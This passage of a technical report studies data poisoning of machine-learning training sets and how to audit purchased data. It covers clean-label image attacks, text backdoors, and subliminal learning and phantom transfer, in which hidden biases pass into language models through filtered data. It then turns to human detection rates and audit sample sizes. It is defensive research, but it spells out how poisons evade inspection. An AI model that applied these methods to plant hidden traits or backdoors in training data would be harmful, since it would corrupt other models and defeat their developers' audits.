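With more poisons and more dimensions, the poisons become the corners of a polytope, a many-sided solid. A linear classifier always assigns each class a convex region, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points, so a region that contains all the poisons must contain everything inside the polytope. Zhu and colleagues also proved that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier will separate it from the poisons.

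Since the attacker can't compute the unknown network's features, the attacker trains several substitute networks $\phi_i$ and alters the poisons $p_j$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{\lVert \phi_i(t) - \sum_j c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j) \rVert^2}{\lVert \phi_i(t) \rVert^2}, \qquad c_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_{ij} = 1.$$

The inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons, which always lies inside the polytope. The weights can differ between networks, so the target may lie in a different part of the polytope in each.

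Zhu and colleagues wanted networks to classify particular pictures of frogs as ships. They altered five pictures of ships in a set of 500 and used the set to retrain the last layer of eight networks. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any network, while the polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of them. When the victim retrained the whole network, the polytope attack worked only if it surrounded the target at several depths of the network. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time against types of network the attacker had used as substitutes, but transferred poorly to one with a very different design.

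Gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced, does not depend on where the poisons lie in feature space. If the attacker could add the target to the training set under a false label $y'$, training would steadily lower the loss on that false label. The attacker instead looks for small changes $\Delta_i$ to correctly labelled pictures that push the weights in the same direction, by minimising

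$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(t, y'),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i)\Big).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. The altered pictures all come from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, so their labels $y_i$ are correct. Gradient matching changes pixels to imitate the effect of a mislabelled target, whereas FLIP imitates the training steps of a backdoored model by changing labels.

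The attacker matches gradients on one trained network with fixed weights, but the victim trains a new network from different, random weights. In Geiping and colleagues' test, the gradients still stayed aligned throughout the new network's training. The poisons must also work after the random crops and flips that developers apply to pictures during training. These changes cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 33%, but it recovered to 91% when the attacker applied the same crops and flips while designing the poisons.

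With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs against a network trained from scratch, compared with about 1% for feature collision. In a separate benchmark with fainter changes, the success rate was 45% on the type of network used to design the poisons and 8% on a very different type. Designing the poisons on a mixture of networks raised the 8% to 35%. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the pictures was enough for 80% success. These rates are from 2020, against the networks of the time, but they still show that a victim can't rely on training from scratch for protection.

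### Making a model rely on a trigger

The attacks described so far change the classification of one chosen picture. Backdoors are harder to plant with correct labels, because a model that can already recognise a bird gains little from learning a patch stamped on it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) stamped a patch on 1,250 pictures, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 class, and left the labels unchanged. They repeated this for each of the ten classes, and the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one.

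Their solution was to make the birds harder to recognise before adding the patch. One method uses a generative network to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The more effective method takes an independently trained classifier and finds the small change that raises its loss the most:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{L}(x', y).$$

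A person still sees a bird, but the network detects features of another class. The patch is now the most reliable sign that the label will be "bird", so the model learns to predict "bird" from the patch even when the rest of the picture resembles something else. The attacker needs this so that the model will later classify a truck with the patch as a bird.

Turner and colleagues checked this explanation by tracking the loss during training. The model fitted the poisoned pictures easily, but its loss on the same pictures without the patch stayed high throughout. They also replaced the designed change with random noise. A little noise usually helped the attack, but heavy noise weakened it, presumably because the noise left no features for the patch to override.

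With a fully visible patch, 75 altered pictures gave more than 50% success for half of the classes. A fainter trigger in all four corners needed about 300 altered pictures, or 0.6% of the training set, when training included random crops and flips. The attacker can use the trigger at full strength after deployment, which raised success to nearly 100% wherever the faint version had exceeded 20%. Larger changes to the pictures would have strengthened the attack but made the labels less believable, so the researchers chose a strength at which every picture they inspected still matched its label.

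Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, redesigned the trigger instead. An arbitrary patch has nothing to do with birds, so a model needs many examples to connect the two. Narcissus computes a faint pattern $\delta$ that makes a substitute network more confident that pictures of birds are birds:

$$\delta^* = \underset{\delta}{\arg\min} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{bird}}} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\ \text{bird}).$$

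The pattern is roughly a concentrated form of the features the network uses to recognise birds. A model that trains on a few birds carrying the pattern learns to treat it as strong evidence for "bird". When the attacker adds the pattern to a picture of a truck, it outweighs the truck's features. The attacker trains the substitute model on unrelated public pictures and then briefly on birds, so the attack requires no access to the other nine classes. In the training pictures, the pattern changes each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255. The attacker triples its strength after deployment.

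The researchers compared attack success rates at very low poison rates on CIFAR-10, a set of celebrity faces and Tiny-ImageNet.

| Attack | Labels on the poisons | CIFAR-10, 25 of 50,000 | Faces, 3 of 12,454 | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | False | 88.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Patch | Correct | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
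| Narcissus | Correct | 97.4% | 99.9% | 85.8% |

The comparison puts the label-consistent attack at a disadvantage, because Turner and colleagues had tested it mostly with 75 pictures or more. Each column also covers only one target class. Even so, 25 pictures is very few. In the purchased set, they would all be in one class of 5,000 pictures, and someone who contributed only to that class could supply them. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

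### Why relabelling fails

If $h(x)$ is an expert's label for input $x$, the attacker chooses an alteration $T$ small enough that

$$h(T(x)) = h(x) = y,$$

where $y$ is the label on file. The expert returns that label, so the audit records an agreement.

Reviewing more images doesn't help. Suppose experts wrongly dispute 2% of correct labels, whether or not the image is poisoned. If they reviewed all 50,000 purchased images, they would flag about 1,000, including an average of 0.5 of the 25 Narcissus images. Adjudication would probably clear any Narcissus image they flagged, because its label is correct.

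Discarding the vendor's labels and having trusted experts label everything from scratch wouldn't help either, because it would produce the same poisoned training set. An expert might still notice a ghostly outline or odd marks in the corners of a picture, but that means inspecting the picture for tampering instead of relabelling it.

### What correct labels cost the attacker

In 2018, an attacker poisoning image data needed the victim's own feature network, but by 2022 examples of one class and some public pictures were enough. Computing time also fell. Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet in under four hours on one graphics processor, and estimated that an earlier method would have taken more than 500 days.

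Using correct labels was a greater handicap for text attacks. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) planted a backdoor in a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, using the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger. The attack reached 100% success with fewer than 300 poisoned reviews when their labels were false, but needed almost 3,000, about 5% of the training set, when the labels were correct. They report that clean-label attacks usually need eight to ten times as many poisons. (They call the attack with false labels "label flipping", but it also inserts the trigger, which makes it dirty-label poisoning.) On a set of emails, the clean-label attack took more than 10,000 poisons and reduced the spam filter's accuracy from 99.4% to 52.5%, a drop that any owner would notice. A large number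 of poisons also makes it more likely that someone reading the data will come across the odd word.

The researchers then cut the number to about a fifth using the same principle as label-consistent attacks on images. Before inserting the trigger, they replaced words so that a classifier misjudged the text. For example, changing "extravagant" to "extreme" in "The extravagant confidence of the exiled aristocracy" made a classifier judge the phrase negative, while its label stayed positive. A reader could reasonably dispute the label "positive" for either version, so some of these poisons may not have clearly correct labels.

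Kirci and Gursoy choose texts that a model already misclassifies or is unsure about, and insert the trigger without otherwise rewriting them. Choosing texts this way strengthened several existing attacks. It could also give a relabelling audit a small chance of catching the poisoned texts, because texts that confuse a model may include many with doubtful labels.

### Text that looks harmless

Developers often fine-tune language models on prompts paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. The answer serves as the label, so a poisoned pair is clean-label if its answer is a correct response to the prompt. An expert who checks whether each answer is correct will approve it.

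Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. In the set-up described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, often begins to name owls as its favourite animal.

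*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a geometrical explanation. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the biased teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1. If training on the teacher's output moves the student by a small step $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\, \delta \cdot \Delta.$$

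For a small enough step, this is negative whenever $\delta \cdot \Delta$ is positive. Learning to produce the teacher's numbers then also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student acquires the preference for owls. This would explain why the effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. But the explanation treats the bias as a change in the teacher's weights, while in the owl experiment it comes from an instruction. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) produced the bias by adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and found that part of the same vector reappeared inside the student.

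Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how robust the effect is. In June, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the size of the addition (its "rank") was medium, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model named them in 8.9%.

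In November, Feng and colleagues showed that the claim about LoRA was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, students with the smallest additions picked up the bias most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest addition named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its weights trained named them 3% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the bias strongly. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so the finding about context may well still hold. This is a problem for auditors because a dataset can look safe in one buyer's test and still corrupt the model of another buyer who trains differently.

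Developers are unlikely to buy lists of numbers as training data, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from short answers to ordinary instructions, such as a request to define a programming term. The answers came from a model with a hidden bias towards, for example, the United Kingdom, and filters removed every visible reference to that country. Student models trained on the filtered answers favoured the same country, even when they came from a different company's model family. The bias survived all 11 defences that the researchers applied to the data, including having another model rephrase every answer.

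Most of these experiments used datasets in which every answer was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A buyer who mixes data from several vendors may therefore dilute this kind of poison. The backdoors that needed only about 250 documents, whatever the model's size, did not depend on the share of poison in this way.

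It is also unclear how invisible the poison is. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* says that even people who know the target can't point to the poison in the data. Feng and colleagues, however, cite follow-up work in which human readers and language models could often identify traces of the preference. A test by Draganov and colleagues may reconcile the two accounts. They trained a classifier to sort answers into five categories, one clean and four poisoned, and it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A single answer contains very little evidence, so a relabelling audit, which judges one answer at a time, would miss a shared slant that a reader might find by looking through many answers.

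Other poisons share no text with the behaviour they produce. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) altered less than 0.005% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model's training text. The model learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the text, so searching the text for either would find nothing. The method is intended for a benign use, letting a dataset's owner prove that someone trained a model on it.

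An attacker may not have to write or alter any examples. Feng and colleagues also tested a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing set of preference labels. It scores each comparison by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" increases a model's leaning towards the preferred answer, and keeps the highest-scoring comparisons. Student models trained on the selection picked up the preference for owls, even though every prompt, answer and label in it was as the original annotators had left it.

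## What human readers catch and what they miss

Security researchers have often treated human inspection as the last defence against data poisoning. The survey by Goldblum and colleagues attributes poisoning to a lack of human supervision over training data, which suggests that human checks would stop it. Zeng and colleagues tested that assumption with professional annotators in their META-SIFT paper, which is mainly about an algorithm for selecting clean data.

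### Sixteen attacks and 48 annotators

The researchers made 16 poisoned datasets from CIFAR-10, one for each attack. Each dataset had 1,000 images, including 100 that the attack had tampered with. Three data-labelling companies supplied 48 annotators, three for each dataset. Each annotator inspected only one dataset, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another attack. A web page showed them each image with its label, and they had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

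| What the attack changed | Attacks | Annotators | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Label and input | 10 | 30 | 10.8% |
| Input only | 5 | 15 | over 86% |

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images as poisoned.

The ten attacks that changed both label and input used very different triggers, from stamped patches to faint distortions of the whole picture. Yet annotators missed these poisons about as rarely as plain label flips, so the false label probably gave most of them away. When the labels were correct, annotators caught fewer than 14% of the poisons, barely more than the share of clean images they flagged, so they did little better than chance. Most of the automated methods in the paper did better than people on these clean-label attacks, though people did far better than the software on false labels.

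If the owner of each dataset had deleted every image that an annotator flagged, the share of flipped labels would have fallen from 10% to about 1%. The share of clean-label poisons would have fallen from 10% to about 9.5%, and the owner would have lost an eleventh of the good data.

### How far the result carries over

The 91.67% that Zeng and colleagues report for label flips comes from only three people, who together made 300 judgements on flipped images and got 275 right. A different three could easily have scored several points higher or lower. The figures for the other two kinds of attack come from more readers.

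The flips were also random. Zeng and colleagues argue that targeted flips would be no harder to spot, because a person judges one image at a time and can't see the pattern. That seems right for trucks labelled "deer" but less convincing for dogs labelled "cat", because the two animals can be hard to tell apart in a picture 32 pixels wide. A random flip gives a dog the label "cat" only one time in nine, whereas almost every new label in Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack was "cat".

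All five input-only attacks were backdoors: the label-consistent attack, Hidden Trigger, and three versions of Narcissus. The study therefore didn't test attacks on a single chosen picture, such as Shafahi and colleagues' fish.

CIFAR-10 shows familiar objects such as trucks, so the annotators needed no special knowledge. Few honest people would argue about the right label, whereas many would argue about preference labels. But the pictures are tiny, which makes the job harder and may account for some of the false alarms. Zeng and colleagues say that the effect of image resolution and subject matter needs further study.

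The annotators also knew that they were looking for poison, and one image in ten contained it. An auditor will rarely be so lucky.

### Can people see the alteration itself?

Readers can find altered inputs when the alteration is visible enough. *WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture. It tested 40 people on 25 traffic signs and 25 altered copies, after teaching them how the attack worked. With older triggers, at most 7.7% of their answers were wrong. With the warped pictures, they mistook 38.6% of the altered copies for genuine, where guessing would give 50%. The test made altered pictures easier to spot, because half of the pictures were altered and people could compare a sign with its own altered copy.

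Attackers have since made their triggers fainter. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) hides a trigger in pictures that developers generate with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to enlarge a small training set. The backdoor worked 71.7% of the time on average over six datasets. The researchers told 20 people what triggers usually look like, then showed them groups of five images, exactly one of them poisoned, using 200 groups from each of three datasets. The participants picked the wrong image 80.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, 80.4% on ImageNet and 79.5% on pictures of cars, compared with the 80% expected from guessing.

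The ImageNet and car pictures were much larger, and people still did no better than chance, which partly answers the question about resolution. In the META-SIFT study, annotators may have noticed something odd and decided it wasn't worth flagging. Here, everyone had to choose an image from every group, so reluctance to flag images can't explain the result.

There is much less evidence for text and code. In a pilot for *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), two of six doctoral students found the one poisoned sentence among 100, but the researchers draw no conclusions from it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) and *SABER* (2024) each tested poisoned code on three readers. Readers of You and Lowd's film reviews disputed many labels that were supposed to be correct, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from pictures.

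### What a flag is worth when poison is rare

A reader who catches 92% of flipped labels sounds reliable. Whether the items that reader flags are really flipped depends heavily on how many flips there are to find. Let $p$ be the poison rate, $s$ the reader's sensitivity (the share of flipped labels flagged) and $f$ the false alarm rate. Then the share of flags that are true is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

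With $s = 0.9167$ and $f = 0.0913$ from the META-SIFT study, the formula gives these results for someone who reads all 50,000 purchased images.

| Poison rate | Flipped labels | Flips caught | False alarms | Flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,583 | 4,109 | 53% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 1,375 | 4,428 | 24% |
| 1% | 500 | 458 | 4,519 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 46 | 4,560 | 1% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because nearly all the images are clean in every row. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 46 true finds are mixed in with more than 4,500 false alarms.

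Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more flips. At a poison rate of 1%, a reader who caught every flip would raise the share of flagged images that are poisoned only from 9% to 10%. A reader who still missed 8% of flips but wrongly flagged only 1% of clean images would raise it to 48%. The META-SIFT false alarm rate may be too high an estimate for an audit that only checks labels, since it averages over annotators who were also looking for signs of tampering in the images. But a purchased dataset also contains ordinary label errors, and readers will rightly flag those without having found an attack.

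Checking every image could still stop an attack, even if most flags were false. The reader in the table would miss 125 of 1,500 flipped labels. Jha and colleagues' attack seldom worked even with its 150 best flips, so the 125 that remained would probably achieve even less. For this to work, the company would have to recheck or discard about 5,800 images.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

The table uses the same catch rate for readers however rare flips are. That rate may be lower when flips are rare, because psychologists studying visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when they seldom appear (the low-prevalence effect).

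In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied visual search with luggage and mammogram screening in mind. Volunteers without special training looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated the overlapping shapes of an X-ray. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, they missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the lowest target frequency as 2%, and describes 2,000 trials in that condition.) False alarms became less common as targets became rarer.

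Experts behave in a similar way. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) collected 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Over nine months, they slipped these into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, with each case going to one radiologist. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the hospital's mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

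The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in a later session where half the cases had cancer. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be due to chance. In the later session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible to someone who expected to see them.

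The two conditions differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers, since one was a clinic and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that radiologists can be expected to try harder for real patients, which would have shifted the result in the opposite direction.

### Reluctance or poorer eyesight?

A reader could miss more rare faults for two different reasons. Bad items might become harder to tell from good ones, or the reader might want stronger evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats each item as producing some amount of evidence in the reader's mind, and the reader flags the item if the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. The reader's ability to tell bad items from good ones is

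$$d' = z(s) - z(f),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Raising the criterion lowers both $s$ and $f$ but leaves $d'$ as it was.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their criterion for reporting one, with an average effect of 1.80 standard deviations. The average change in sensitivity ($d'$) was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The 1.80 figure may be inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data, but the direction of the shift is well established.

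In this report, as in medicine, "sensitivity" means the share of bad items that a reader flags. Psychologists often use the word for $d'$ instead, and Wolfe (2022) avoids it in *How one block of trials influences the next* because of this ambiguity. Sensitivity as defined here falls when bad items are rare, even though readers can still tell bad items from good ones as well as before.

For the META-SIFT annotators, $d'$ on flipped labels was about $1.38 - (-1.33) = 2.71$. Suppose rarity made them miss 30% of the flips, as it did the radiologists, without changing $d'$. Since $z(0.70)$ is 0.52, $z(f)$ would be about $-2.19$, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1.4%. In a purchased set with 500 flips, they would catch 350 instead of 458 but raise only about 700 false alarms instead of 4,519. A third of their flags would be correct. Rarity could therefore make each flag more likely to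 be correct while letting 150 flips through instead of 42. An auditor who still assumed a sensitivity of 92% would underestimate how many flips remained.

### Does this happen when people check labels?

None of these experiments asked people to check labels at a poison rate of 1%. Looking for a knife in a suitcase also differs from judging a picture of one dog, because a person can give up on a cluttered picture before looking everywhere, and there is much less to search with only one object.

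The closest evidence comes from Wolfe's 2022 experiment, in which 803 people, from complete novices to doctors, used a medical image labelling app to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each block of 80 images contained either 20% or 50% melanomas. When the app told people after each image whether they were right, they were more reluctant to answer "melanoma" in the 20% blocks and missed more melanomas. Without that feedback, the difference disappeared. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* likewise found a strong shift among people who got feedback while identifying blood cells.

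Label auditors seldom learn straight away whether they were right, so they may be less affected than these figures suggest. They may even drift in the opposite direction and start to flag doubtful labels when they find few wrong ones, much as people in some experiments without feedback began to call purple dots blue when they saw fewer and fewer blue ones. But auditors may still miss wrong labels, since radiologists also get little instant feedback in their daily work and still missed 30% of the cancers.

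Other results suggest that the tendency to miss rare targets depends on the task and on how people do it. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Checking labels on images of trucks and dogs would also be fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are slips they would correct if allowed to. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. If either explanation is right, an audit tool that lets readers go back and limits how long they work should help.

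Readers may miss extremely rare faults even more often than any of the experiments at 1% suggest. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players inspect luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Fifty flipped labels in 50,000 would be that rare. Detection seemed to depend on how often each particular item appeared, so readers who regularly find ordinary label errors could still overlook an unusual kind of fault.

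Practice with common faults may counteract some of this. In Wolfe's experiment, people who completed a block with feedback, in which half the lesions were melanomas, were readier to answer "melanoma" in the next block. The effect was no weaker in the second half of the next block, or when people took a break between blocks. An auditor could give readers similar practice, although it would probably also cause more false alarms. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases into radiologists' normal work to measure what they miss. Seeded items serve the same purpose in a relabelling audit.

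## How many items to audit

A company that has bought 50,000 images will seldom want to pay experts to relabel them all, but it can have them relabel a random sample. A sample of a few hundred is enough to detect the larger label-flipping attacks, though no affordable sample will reliably detect an attack that needs only a handful of false labels. Relabelling can't detect clean-label poisoning, whatever the sample size.

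### The chance of finding at least one flip

Suppose a dataset has $N$ items, $M$ of them with flipped labels, and an auditor picks $n$ different items at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ possible samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{N-M}{n}$ of them contain no flips. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-M}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} = 1 - \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{N-M-k}{N-k}.$$

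Each factor in the product is the chance that the next item is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. If the sample is a small part of the dataset, every factor is close to $1-p$, where $p = M/N$ is the poison rate, and the chance of finding a flip is about

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The approximation slightly understates the true chance, so an auditor who relies on it will read a few items too many.

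For a 95% chance, $(1-p)^n$ must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, apply it to checking election results: read enough items to expect three bad ones on average, and you will see at least one about 95% of the time. For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6, which Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, rounds up to a "Rule of Five".

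The rule doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach.

The rule overshoots when there are very few flips. For five flips in 50,000 images it asks for 30,000 readings. It is easier in this case to follow the flips instead of the readings. If the auditor reads a share $q$ of the dataset, each flip escapes with probability $1-q$, and all five escape with probability of about $(1-q)^5$. Setting that to 0.05 gives $1-q = 0.55$, so the auditor has to read 45% of the images. Aslam and colleagues refine this into a formula that works for any number of flips:

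$$n = \left(N - \frac{M-1}{2}\right)\left(1 - 0.05^{1/M}\right).$$

They proved that its answer is never too small. In their tests on sets of up to 10,000 items, it was never more than one too large.

All these formulas assume that a reader recognises every flip. A reader with sensitivity $s$ catches only a fraction $s$ of the flips, so $p \times s$ replaces $p$ in the formulas. The table uses sensitivities of 100%, 92% and 70%. Zeng and colleagues measured 92% for flipped labels, and readers might manage 70% if rarity affects them as it affected the radiologists.

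| Poison rate | Flips in 50,000 | Readings, perfect readers | Readings, 92% sensitivity | Readings, 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,500 | 99 | 108 | 142 |
| 1% | 500 | 298 | 325 | 426 |
| 0.6% | 300 | 496 | 541 | 709 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2,910 | 3,170 | 4,150 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 22,500 | 24,600 | 32,200 |

A lower poison rate increases the number of readings much more than imperfect readers do. Readers who catch only 70% of the poisoned items they read need less than 50% more readings than perfect readers. A tenfold drop in the poison rate requires about ten times as many, as long as the sample remains a small part of the dataset.

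These numbers are minimums. Auditors in other fields call this method discovery sampling, and PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* applies the same mathematics to finding unacceptable patches on a surface. According to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, these auditors expect the inventory to be in order, so a single defective item is unusual and often triggers action. But labelled data nearly always contains ordinary errors, so an auditor who reads 99 images and finds three wrong labels probably still can't tell whether anyone planted them.

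### How few flips should the audit be able to find?

The auditor has to choose $M$ before reading any items. Rivest reasons that a cheat who wants to avoid detection will corrupt only as many items as necessary, so the audit should be able to detect corruption of that size. In an election, the margin of victory determines how many items that is. If nobody would dare to change more than 20% of the votes in a precinct, then overturning a 1% margin across 400 precincts requires corrupting at least 10 of them, and officials have to check 103 precincts to have a 95% chance of finding a corrupted one.

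For a dataset, the number of flips an audit should be able to detect has to come from research on attacks. Jha and colleagues' strongest trigger reached 95.3% success with 300 flips, which puts the purchased set in the 0.6% row of the table and requires roughly 540 readings by good human readers. Three hundred flips is a reasonable target for now, but it is less secure than a margin of victory because a better attack could lower it. It also covers only backdoors, and making the model misclassify one particular picture may take only a few false labels. To have a 95% chance of finding a single flip, the company would have to read 95% of the images. Rivest acknowledges that ruling out any tampering means testing everything.

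Buyers often audit a fixed percentage of items instead, as California did when it required an audit of 1% of its precincts. Aslam and colleagues show that such rules have no general statistical justification. By the Rule of Three, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of detecting 300 bad items, whatever the size of the dataset. For the purchased set, 300 happens to be about the number the audit needs to detect. In a set of 5,000 images, 300 would be 6% of the labels, and a much smaller attack would probably go undetected.

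### Accepting or rejecting a whole dataset

Some ordinary errors are inevitable, so a buyer who rejected every dataset with a wrong label in the sample would reject nearly every dataset. Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, allows for a tolerable number of faults. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) adapted it to labels in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*.

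The buyer first sets an acceptable error rate $p_a$ and a higher, unacceptable rate $p_r$. Two risks go with them. The producer's risk $\alpha$ is the chance of rejecting a dataset whose error rate is only $p_a$, and the consumer's risk $\beta$ is the chance of accepting one whose error rate is $p_r$. Under a single plan, the auditor reads $n$ items and rejects the dataset if more than $c$ labels are wrong. If $X$ is the number of wrong labels in the sample, the plan must satisfy

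$$\Pr[X \le c \mid p_a] \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[X \le c \mid p_r] \le \beta.$$

Klie and colleagues' strict settings are $p_a$ = 1%, $p_r$ = 3%, $\alpha$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 10%. For a large dataset, 600 readings with up to 12 errors allowed would satisfy them. If the error rate is 1%, the auditor expects six errors and has a less than 1% chance of finding more than 12. If it is 3%, the auditor expects 18 errors and has about a 9% chance of finding 12 or fewer.

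A double plan starts with a smaller sample. The auditor accepts the dataset if that sample contains very few errors, rejects it if it contains many, and reads a second sample only if the result falls in between.

In a sequential plan, the auditor reconsiders the verdict after every reading. The auditor keeps a running ratio of the likelihood of the results so far at an error rate of 3% to their likelihood at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A correct label multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, and a wrong label multiplies it by 3. In the textbook version, the auditor accepts the dataset when the ratio falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, about 0.1, and rejects it when the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is 90. The auditor can therefore accept the dataset if the first 113 labels are all correct, or reject it if five of the first 50 are wrong.

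If the true error rate lies between 1% and 3%, the ratio can take a long time to reach either limit. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend a curtailed version, which stops once it has used as many readings as the single plan and then applies that plan's limit.

They simulated 1,000 audits of each of two text datasets in which earlier researchers had counted the errors. IMDB, which contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, has 499 errors in 24,799 items (2.0%). CoNLL 2003, in which annotators marked names, has errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.4%). The table shows the average number of readings under the strict settings. For comparison, it also shows the sample size needed to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point if the auditor's initial guess is 1% or 3%.

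| Method | IMDB | CoNLL 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 682 | 585 |
| Double plan, curtailed | 683 | 361 |
| Sequential plan, curtailed | 462 | 92 |
| Confidence interval | 992 to 1,993 | 803 to 1,389 |

Sequential sampling saves the most when a dataset clearly has an unacceptable error rate. Almost every simulated audit of CoNLL 2003 rejected it, after 92 readings on average. IMDB's error rate fell between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, so some simulated audits accepted it and others rejected it. An owner who needs to know the error rate itself still has to audit enough items for the confidence interval.

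The figures for the single plan look somewhat too high. Klie and colleagues list a consumer's risk of 10%, but a sample of 682 fits a risk of 5%. The 600-reading plan above already meets the settings they list.

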